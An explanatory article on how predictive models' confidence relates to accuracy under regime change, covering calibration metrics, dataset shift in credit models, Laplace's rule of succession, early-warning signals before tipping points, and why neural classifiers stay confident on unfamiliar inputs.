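# Overconfident models under regime change: why confidence can peak before failure, and what it means for risk systems

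## Confidence, calibration and regime change

A predictive model uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, what a photograph shows, or how far a share price may fall by tomorrow. It learns the link between the two from past cases. Many models also estimate how likely each prediction is to be right, and people use that estimate to make decisions. For example, a lender approves a loan when the model predicts repayment with high confidence, and a clinic sends a scan to a doctor when the model's confidence in its reading is low.

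A model's confidence score is based on past cases, and the conditions that produced those cases can change. The model may then remain highly confident while its predictions fail, and its confidence can even be near its peak shortly before the failure. Judging how often this happens, and whether it could serve as a warning, requires distinguishing several statistical concepts that people often lump together as "certainty".

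### Confidence in a class and in a quantity

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for each answer and passing the scores through a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive and add up to one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "fox" become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, so the network's answer is "dog" and its confidence is 84%. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the probability of the chosen answer the maximum softmax probability.

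When a model has only two possible answers, high confidence in one can look like low risk. A credit model that puts an applicant's chance of default at 5% has 95% confidence that the applicant will repay. Financial models usually report the risk rather than the confidence.

When a model forecasts a quantity, the width of its range shows how confident it is. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time (Valdenegro-Toro, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026), and at a fixed level a narrower interval means a more confident forecast. Suppose a model treats tomorrow's return on a share as bell-shaped around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. Its 95% interval runs from −1.96% to +1.96%. If the true standard deviation has doubled to 2%, that interval will catch only about 67% of returns. Banks' value-at-risk is one edge of such a range, a loss that actual losses should exceed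 on only a small share of days.

### Calibration

Confidence is a claim about accuracy, and anyone who has the outcomes can check it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out right. A classifier has perfect calibration when

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

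A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower than its accuracy. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) quotes an article about an extreme case of overconfidence, a US Air Force target classifier that was right 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence.

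No finite set of predictions allows a check at every value of p, so practitioners sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. They compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Using a few wide bins hides differences in calibration within each bin, while using many narrow ones leaves too few predictions in each for a stable estimate. A large gap between accuracy and confidence barely changes the average if the bin has few predictions, even if those are the decisions that matter most.

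Guo and colleagues used ECE to show that the deep image classifiers of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the confidence of a small network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy. But Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that good calibration on one dataset does not guarantee good calibration on another. A regime change in effect gives the model a new dataset without warning.

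### Scoring probabilities and rankings

ECE has a loophole. If 6% of borrowers default, a model that gives every applicant a 6% chance of default is perfectly calibrated and quite useless, since it cannot tell one applicant from another. Proper scoring rules close the loophole: a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities. The two most common, for an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), are

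Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

and lower is better for both. A line of algebra shows why honesty pays under the Brier score. If the event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which vanishes when p equals q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the price of an uncertain world, and no forecaster can avoid it. Log loss also rewards the true probability but punishes misplaced certainty far more harshly. A wrong prediction costs 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, and the cost has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty for a single prediction never exceeds 1. (A related score, CRPS, does the same job for forecasts of quantities.)

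Sometimes only the order of the cases matters, such as when a bank has staff to review just the hundred riskiest loans. The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the chance that a warning signal ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ordering, so halving every predicted default rate leaves it unchanged, even though well-calibrated predictions would then be far too low. Improving calibration can also damage the ordering. Zhu and colleagues found that many popular calibration methods made confidence worse at separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

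### Noise in the world and ignorance in the model

A probability of 50% can reflect either chance or a lack of data. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads however many times someone has tossed it. A model with very little data on a certain kind of borrower may also give a probability of 50%, but more data would improve that estimate.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world. Two borrowers may have identical records, and one of them falls ill and defaults; a longer history of past loans would not have told them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and it shrinks as relevant data accumulate. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would fix much of that.

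Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a study of models that rank stocks, argues that an investor should hold smaller positions when noise increases, but should stop acting on the model when conditions no longer resemble those it learned from. An investor cannot tell which to do from a single figure that combines both kinds of uncertainty. But the two are hard to separate in practice. Sanderink cites earlier tests in which methods for doing so rarely separated them cleanly and had particular trouble when the inputs had shifted.

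### Regime change

A regime is a period in which the process generating the data stays roughly the same. A regime change is a lasting change in that process, sudden or gradual. One bad month is not a regime change, since an unchanged process can also produce one. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) represents a sudden change as a changepoint, a moment when the probability distribution that generates each pair of input and outcome switches to a different one. Real changes can be harder to date. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) followed credit-card default models, built on data from 2003 to 2005, into the subprime mortgage crisis. It dated the start of the stock-market crash to December 2007 but aimed to detect the change in the models' performance as long before then as possible.

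What changes matters as much as when. Write X for the inputs, such as an applicant's income and debts, and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. Their joint distribution splits into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes who applies, and P(Y | X) describes how likely a given kind of applicant is to default.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. Suppose a lender opens an online channel, and the share of applicants with heavy debts rises from 10% to 30%. Heavily indebted applicants default 20% of the time and the others 5%, just as before. The lender's overall default rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%, but a model with the right figure for each group remains perfectly calibrated. But Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, notes that a sound credit model can get worse when its applicants move to a region where the training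 data are thin.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), and it can occur without any change in the inputs. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (2021) describes a borrower whom a bank's model had rated as good, but who lost his job in the COVID-19 pandemic and defaulted. Though the application form and credit history behind the rating had not changed, they no longer indicated the same risk of default.

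Actual episodes tend to mix the two. Lockdowns also raised unemployment and debt, so the inputs changed too. *DriftSurf* (2020) points to an error in the opposite direction, where an old model would have treated people in temporary difficulty as serious credit risks. In Brazilian credit data, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tracked the total shift alongside the shift in inputs. The two curves diverged after February 2020, which suggests that a changing mix of borrowers could no longer explain the whole shift.

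Another pattern is label shift, in which the share of defaulters changes but the characteristics of defaulters and of repayers stay the same. This multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, so the model's ranking of applicants still holds but its probabilities are all wrong.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) found a very similar pattern in loans from the US online lender LendingClub. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, they trained three types of model on loans made in 2013 and tested them on loans made in 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. AUROC held steady, at 0.61 to 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.62 to 0.66 on the 2016 loans, but ECE on the 2016 loans was between 0.07 and 0.08. Adding one constant to every applicant's log-odds removed most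 of that error, though the constant was chosen with hindsight from the 2016 default rate. A bank monitoring only AUROC would have missed the problem and charged too little for risk.

The public data leave out loans that were still unresolved, so the rise in the default rate may reflect different borrowers, an unrepresentative selection of the later loans, or both. Shoeibi and colleagues rightly do not choose between these explanations, so their result does not prove concept shift.

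Market turbulence is also an unreliable sign of regime change. In the US stocks Sanderink studied, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings over 90 days fell to about −0.07 in 2021 and about zero in 2024, without a matching signal in volatility.

### A thousand predictions, before and after

Take a classifier that makes 1,000 predictions, 600 of them at 90% confidence and 400 at 70%. Before a regime change, 88% of the first group and 65% of the second turn out right, which makes 528 + 260 = 788 correct answers. The model is slightly overconfident:

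ECE = 0.6 × |0.88 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.012 + 0.020 = 0.032

Even this small error could be partly due to chance, since a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.013 on average with groups of this size.

After the change the model again makes 600 predictions at 90% and 400 at 70%, but now only 70% and 50% of them are right, or 420 + 200 = 620 in all:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.70| = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

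Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of 20 percentage points in groups this large. The other measures change too. In the table, the Brier score and log loss score each confidence as a forecast that the prediction is right. AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction has lower confidence than a right one, counting ties as half.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 82% | 82% |
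| Accuracy | 78.8% | 62% |
| ECE | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| Log loss | 0.483 | 0.771 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Giving every prediction a 50% chance of being right would produce a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. After the change, the model's stated confidence does worse on both measures. It still carries some information, since predictions at 90% are right more often than predictions at 70%, but anyone who treats these figures as actual probabilities would do better to assume 50% for every prediction.

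Mean confidence is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% in both periods. The full distribution of confidence values is also the same, so a dashboard that showed only confidence would show no change. A fixed model computes its confidence from the inputs alone, so if the same kinds of input keep arriving, its confidence stays the same even when the outcomes change. Every measure in the table that changed requires the true outcomes. This is the central difficulty in monitoring a deployed model, because outcomes can take a long time to appear. A borrower, for example, may take months or years to default.

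## What it means to say that confidence peaks before failure

### The chicken and the turkey

The worry that experience can mislead predates machine learning. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Repetition leads animals and people to expect more of the same, but Russell asked whether it also gives them any good reason to. The chicken's expectation was wrong, but Russell does not suggest that the chicken was more confident on its last morning than on its hundredth.

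Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader, uses the story of a turkey to show how confidence can peak before failure in *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan* (2007). People feed the turkey every day, and each meal strengthens its belief that they always will. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, they kill it. Taleb writes that the turkey's "feeling of safety reached its maximum when the risk was at the highest".

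Confidence and risk need not peak together. In Taleb's example of a turkey fed daily until its slaughter, the turkey's confidence rises because the meals keep coming, while the risk rises because the butcher has a date in mind. A turkey that faced the same tiny chance of slaughter every day would also have felt safest on its last morning, though the danger was no greater than usual. Taleb adds that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, who knew the date, which the turkey could not have learned from more meals.

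### Three claims

Someone who says that a model's confidence peaks before failure may mean any of the following:

- Confidence rises through a calm period, and so is highest at the end of it.
- Confidence stays high after the world has changed.
- High confidence predicts failure, or helps to cause it.

These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

A record of a model's confidence over a calm period is enough to show whether that confidence rose. A long run of correct predictions can make a model more confident only if it keeps learning from outcomes. If confidence does rise throughout the calm period, it almost automatically peaks just before the failure, because the failure ends that period.

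Showing that confidence outlasts a change takes more evidence. An investigator needs a date for the change that does not come from the model's own errors, and measurements of both confidence and accuracy before and after that date. The 1,000 predictions in the previous section fit this description. Neural networks on unfamiliar inputs are a related, much-studied case. A fair test also has to account for how soon anyone could have noticed the change. On the first day after a sudden change, nobody has seen an outcome from the new regime, so high confidence that day may not be a mistake.

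The claim that high confidence predicts failure is the boldest of the three, and people often assert it on evidence for the other two. For it to be true, failures must be more common where confidence is higher, among otherwise similar cases. High confidence must therefore have an AUROC above 0.5 as a warning of failure. In the 1,000 predictions after the change, the model was badly overconfident, but low confidence still had an AUROC of 0.60 as a warning of wrong answers. High confidence would have scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

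It is a separate claim that confidence causes failure. Taleb argues in the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, that surprise can bring about a disaster or make it worse. Had people expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, fewer would have lived on the exposed coasts and there would have been a warning system. False confidence increased the damage but not the chance of the tsunami. Taleb's other example, the attacks of September 11, 2001, is stronger because precautions would have prevented them. In finance, the suspected route is borrowing. A low estimate of risk lets a bank borrow more, and the same fall in prices then does more harm, which is why economists have looked at low volatility before banking crises. The cleanest test would alter the reported confidence at random, leave everything else alone and count the failures. Nobody can do that to a banking system, so the evidence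 there has to come from history.

### Confidence that rises by arithmetic

A forecaster's confidence can rise steadily and peak just before failure even if nothing in the world is changing. The simplest demonstration comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) how likely an event is to happen again when it has happened every time so far.

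Call the unknown chance of success p. Laplace treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, and then gives each value a weight according to how well it accounts for the run. A run of n successes has probability pⁿ. Averaging p with those weights gives

P(next success) = ∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. It gives 91.7% after 10 successes, 99.0% after 100 and 99.9% after 1,000. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one.

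After n successes and no failures, the predicted chance of failure is 1/(n + 2). This shrinks with every success and rises only after a failure, so the forecaster's confidence is always at its highest so far when the first failure arrives, whether the true risk has been rising, falling or constant. If the first failure comes on the 1,001st attempt, the predicted risk doubles from about 0.1% to about 0.2%.

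A forecaster can also be at its most confident without being overconfident. Suppose the true chance of failure is 1% every day. In every run, the predicted risk is at its lowest yet on the day of the first failure. But it is still above 1% in about 63% of runs, so the forecaster is too cautious even then, and it is overconfident in only about 37%.

Confidence can peak just before failure even when the rule is perfectly calibrated. If many processes have true chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Laplace assumed, then among those that have succeeded 1,000 times in a row, on average one in 1,002 will fail on the next trial, as the rule predicts. Each of those failures comes when the forecaster is more confident than ever before, though the forecaster has made no error.

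The height of the peak depends on assumptions made before the first observation. Laplace mentions that the naturalist Buffon put the chance of no sunrise at 1/2ⁿ after n sunrises. Buffon's formula reaches 99.9% confidence after ten sunrises, while Laplace's rule takes about 1,000. Laplace thought Buffon's formula plainly wrong. Under both, confidence peaks just before the first missed sunrise.

### The runs that did not fail

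Suppose a company owns 10,000 identical machines, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking down on any given day, and uses Laplace's rule to forecast each machine's chance of getting through the next day without a breakdown. After 1,000 days, about 3,680 machines have never broken down. About four of those break down on day 1,001. An investigator who pulls the records of those four will find that each machine's forecast was 99.9% that morning, higher than ever before.

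The other 3,670 or so had the same forecast on the same morning. Record confidence preceded every uneventful day as well as every breakdown, so it was useless as a warning. The investigator could not have learned this from the four failures alone.

The investigator has to compare runs of equal length. If the four failed machines were compared with working ones installed 30 days ago, confidence would be 99.9% for the failed machines and 97% for the working ones. High confidence would then look like a danger sign, even though the difference came only from the machines' ages.

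This mistake can also arise with signals that do not depend on length. Ecologists have long searched the records of collapsed ecosystems for early warnings such as rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the similarity of each value to the one before it). Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept every parameter constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards collapse, but some runs collapsed anyway by chance.

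Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise just before collapse in the 266 collapsed runs than in series of the same length from all the simulations. This apparent warning was the start of the collapse itself. A population far below its usual size tends to bounce back, so one that reaches the threshold must get there through a quick string of losses. Those losses take it far from its average, which raises the variance, and each value is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation.

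Another ecologist, Drake, suggested that forecasters might use this pattern. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the pattern appears before any large swing. They found it in a model with only one stable state, which has no other state to collapse into. A forecaster who raised an alarm each time the pattern appeared would mostly be warning of swings that reverse.

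The "prosecutor's fallacy" in the earlier title comes from a 1968 criminal case in California. The prosecution showed that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match a witness's description, and treated that small probability as the chance that the matching defendant was innocent. The equivalent error here is to confuse the share of collapses that had a warning with the share of warnings that lead to a collapse. Suppose 1% of systems are about to collapse, and a signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Then only about 4% of the systems showing the signal are about to collapse.

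Controlled experiments avoid the problem because they keep the runs that did not fail, while historical case studies usually leave out such cases. Taleb concedes in the prologue that a succession of anecdotes selected to fit a story is not evidence. The turkey example illustrates well how confidence can mislead, but it does not show how often this happens.

### A floor under the predicted risk

Laplace's rule assumes one fixed chance of success that lasts for ever, and so has no room for a regime change. A simple repair is to add a daily chance, h, of a change that causes immediate failure. The next day then goes well only if no change occurs and the ordinary process also succeeds:

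P(next success) = (1 − h) × (n + 1) / (n + 2)

A long run of successes shows that no change has happened yet, but it does not lower h, because the forecaster fixed h in advance. With h at 0.2%, the predicted risks are as follows.

| Successes so far | Predicted risk, Laplace's rule | Predicted risk with a 0.2% daily chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 1.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
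| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Confidence still peaks at the last success, but the predicted risk can never fall below 0.2%. The difference is trivial after 10 successes but large after 1,000, when the added 0.2% makes up two-thirds of the predicted risk. Suppose each success earns $1 and a failure costs $500. After 1,000 successes, the expected value of the next attempt is a gain of about 50 cents under Laplace's rule and a loss of about 50 cents under the version with the floor.

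With a constant floor, the turkey's estimated risk on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving would have been 0.3%, when the true risk was close to 100%. The floor prevents a model from treating a long calm as near-proof of safety, but it doesn't help predict when the calm will end.

An obvious objection to the 0.2% figure is that a run of 1,000 days without a change contains no example from which to estimate it. A run that long would happen 13.5% of the time if the daily chance of a change were 0.2%, and 82% of the time if it were 0.02%. The run is therefore evidence for the smaller figure but doesn't rule out the larger one, and it is nearly as compatible with 0.02% as with zero.

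Estimating h from the run itself does not help. If the forecaster also applies Laplace's reasoning to the chance of a change, that chance becomes 1/(n + 2) too. The total predicted risk is then about 0.2% after 1,000 successes and 0.02% after 10,000. This is twice the risk that Laplace's rule gives alone, but it has no floor and keeps falling towards zero.

A lasting floor therefore needs information from outside the run, such as the histories of other markets. Suppose an analyst follows 20 comparable markets for 1,000 days each and finds ten regime changes. The estimated rate is 10 in 20,000 market-days, or 0.05% a day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.09%. That interval is valid only if the markets are comparable and the changes were independent. If one worldwide crisis caused all ten, the evidence is closer to one event than to ten, and the estimate is much less certain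 than the interval suggests.

Another source is knowledge of how the process works. After his sunrise calculation, Laplace warned that the odds of another sunrise were far higher for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise. Such knowledge can also lower confidence, as the butcher's does. A lender who knows that its borrowers stay solvent because of a government subsidy, and that parliament votes on the subsidy every year, has good reason to set a floor on its estimated default rate even if no borrower has ever defaulted.

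The objection is correct that the value of h will often be partly a judgement. But leaving h out is also a judgement, because it assumes that the chance of a regime change is exactly zero, which no run of successes can establish. A sensible forecaster would try several values of h and check whether the decision changes. In the example with the $500 loss, it changes when h is about 0.1%, so the forecaster needs to judge only whether a regime change is likelier than about once in 1,000 days, which is still hard but much easier than finding the exact rate.

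### Tipping points that give a warning

In the cases discussed so far, the days before a failure look like any other calm days. Some systems instead become visibly less steady as they approach a breakdown, and a model's confidence may well fall before the failure.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory and evidence for systems with a tipping point, a threshold at which a small further change in conditions moves the system into a different state. Far from the threshold, such a system recovers quickly from small disturbances. Recovery slows as the system nears the threshold, an effect known as critical slowing down. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so each value resembles the last more closely and the values stray further from their average.

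A short equation shows both effects. Let yₜ be the system's distance from its stable state at time t:

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + σ·εₜ

Here εₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, σ is the size of the shocks, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The autocorrelation between neighbouring values is a, and the variance is

Var(y) = σ² / (1 − a²)

As recovery slows, the autocorrelation a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the standard deviation doubles, even though the shocks are no larger. Scheffer and colleagues report that in a simulated population under increasingly heavy harvesting, the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091 and the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90.

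The effect on a model's confidence depends on what the model forecasts. If it bases its range on the recent spread of values, the range will widen as the threshold approaches, and confidence will fall before the failure. If it forecasts one step ahead from the current value, its range depends only on the size of the shocks, σ, which has not changed, so the range stays as narrow as before. Two sound models of the same system can therefore differ in whether their confidence falls before the failure.

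The best evidence that real systems slow down in this way comes from experiments, which avoid the selection effect. Dai and colleagues, in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), grew replicate populations of yeast and found that fluctuations in their density became larger and lasted longer near the point of collapse. Carpenter and colleagues, in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), destabilised a lake's food web by gradually adding top predators over three years, and monitored an untouched neighbouring lake as a control. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete, though the experiment had only one lake of each kind.

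The historical evidence is weaker. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. But the researchers chose those episodes because they ended in an abrupt change, and the simulations of collapsing populations show that chance alone can produce such a trend in records chosen that way.

### Tipping points that do not

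Critical slowing down occurs only when a system approaches a threshold gradually, and many systems fail without doing so. Scheffer and colleagues mention two ways a system can shift without warning. A rare extreme event may push it into another state while it is still far from the threshold, or outside conditions may change quickly and permanently. For credit models, the 2020 lockdowns look like an example of such a change in conditions. Governments imposed them within weeks, and borrowers' earlier payment records could hardly have contained any sign of them.

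Even a slow approach to a tipping point does not guarantee a warning. The usual signals assume that a stable system has a smooth potential, often pictured as a smooth valley with a ball in it. As the tipping point nears, the valley floor flattens and the ball rolls back more slowly. In *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (2010), Hastings and Wysham argued that many ecological systems have no smooth potential because they combine strong nonlinearity with a variable environment. They simulated several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions to illustrate regime shifts that the typical indicators would miss. How many real systems behave this way is an open question that simulations alone cannot settle.

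In other cases the variance falls, and these come closest to the turkey's mistake. Dakos and colleagues, in *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation as indicators of critical slowing down* (2012), showed with algebra and simulations that variance can decrease close to a transition. Near the threshold, an ecosystem may become less sensitive to fluctuations in its surroundings, such as changes in the weather, or respond too slowly to follow rapid ones. Variance can also look too low in a short record, because near a transition most of the movement consists of slow swings that take longer than the record to complete.

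A model that estimates risk from variance alone would then give a narrower range as the danger grew. Approaching the threshold helps to cause the calm, so the narrower range is not just a statistical effect of a long run of data. But an analyst could not treat low variance as a warning, because a system that is becoming more stable also fluctuates less. Autocorrelation can help to distinguish the two cases. It falls when a system recovers faster from shocks, and it rose in every transition that Dakos and colleagues analysed, including those in which variance fell.

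## Why classifiers stay certain on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers usually stop training a neural network before they deploy it, so a run of successes cannot make it more confident. Its confidence changes only when its inputs change, and then often by too little.

### From scores to probabilities

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 103, 101 and 100 for "dog", "cat" and "fox" give the same 84% confidence in "dog" as scores of 3, 1 and 0. The listed answers also share all the probability, so nothing is left for "none of these". A picture of a teapot will therefore get low confidence only if the scores for the three animals happen to be close together.

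Ordinary training does nothing to make a classifier uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. It adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the right answer on labelled examples. If those examples contain only dogs, cats and foxes, the network's scores for a teapot are a by-product of whatever it learned in order to tell those animals apart.

Larger scores also mean higher confidence, even if their proportions stay the same. Doubling the scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises confidence in "dog" from 84% to 98%, and tripling them raises it to 99.7%. An input that scales up the scores will make the network more certain, whether or not the input contains more evidence of a dog.

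### Near-certainty far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a very common kind of network, some inputs can make the class scores differ by arbitrarily large amounts. A ReLU unit, the building block of these networks, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula.

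Now take an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and multiply every value by a growing number α. The inputs αx lie on a straight line leading away from zero. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From then on the score for class k is

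fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds that region's weights for class k and aₖ is its constant. Call the class with the largest vₖ · x class 1. The network's confidence in it is

1 / (1 + Σₖ exp[−α(v₁ − vₖ) · x + aₖ − a₁])

with the sum running over the other classes. As α grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. Suppose the scores for dog, cat and fox grow by 2, 1.5 and 1 for each unit of α, and the constants are zero. Confidence in "dog" is 51% at α = 1, 67% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10.

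The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or similar units and the usual kinds of pooling. It does not cover transformers, the design behind most current vision-language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues expect almost any ordinarily trained network to meet. The result holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie exactly, and applies only if inputs can grow without limit.

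Dividing all the scores by a fixed number does not prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because an input farther from the training data can still reach the same confidence. Refusing to act on low-confidence answers does not help either, because the classifier's answers on these inputs have high confidence.

### Why real shifts are less extreme

Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but after the researchers forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to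 at least 98.7% of the inputs. Meaningless images that receive very high confidence therefore exist, although the researchers found these by deliberately searching for them.

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images that nobody had tuned in this way. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It was right on 91% of new images from the same set, with average confidence of 95%. Its average confidence fell to 80% on images of house numbers, where its accuracy was zero because none of the ten classes was a house number.

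Many real shifts do not push inputs outwards. Darkening a photograph multiplies its pixel values by less than one, whereas the theorem concerns inputs that are scaled up. But financial inputs such as income or trading volume have no natural ceiling. A ReLU network that ranks shares could come closer to the theorem's limit if trading volume rose to 100 times anything in its training data, unless engineers had capped the inputs.

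### How confidence and accuracy fall together

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested models on inputs that moved gradually away from the training data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the 1,000-class ImageNet, then degraded the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also rotated handwritten digits, gave a text classifier newsgroup posts on topics outside its training data, and scrambled some inputs to a model that predicts clicks on online ads.

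The study compared plain softmax confidence with several alternatives on each task. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, chosen to give the best log loss on held-out familiar data. With T = 2, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in "dog" drops from 84% to 63%. The answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Dropout switches off random units in each of many runs and averages the results.

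An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. If six of ten networks assign 95% to "dog" and 5% to "cat", and the other four do the opposite, the ensemble's confidence in "dog" is only 59%.

For every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the degradation grew. The table shows the expected calibration error across the 80 degraded versions of each test set.

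| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on mild shifts, but on CIFAR-10 its error more than tripled between the median and the upper quartile. On the advertising data its median error was 0.113, worse than plain softmax at 0.097. Ensembles of ten networks held up best on images. Their size doesn't seem to explain this, since Ovadia and colleagues found that networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

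Confidence can fall even as calibration error grows. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, tracked average confidence on degraded ImageNet images and found that it fell at every step in severity for every model they tested, but by less than accuracy did. If confidence drops from 90% to 70% while accuracy drops from 88% to 50%, the model is less confident, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has grown from 2 to 20 percentage points. Average confidence therefore often moves in the same direction as accuracy but understates how far accuracy has fallen.

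### Images that raise confidence

Classifiers can also be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Lu and colleagues compared ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, and ensembles of up to 30 ResNets with the epinet, a small network added to a larger one to represent epistemic uncertainty. One test set, ImageNet-O, contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both the ResNets and the ensembles were more confident, on average, on these photographs than on familiar ones. The epinet did slightly better, but its confidence still barely separated the two groups.

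ImageNet-O contains only images of unfamiliar objects that a 50-layer ResNet had confidently put into one of the known classes. The ensembles consisted of networks of the same design, so the selection of images partly explains the result. The result shows that confidence can be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and that 30 networks can share a mistake, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

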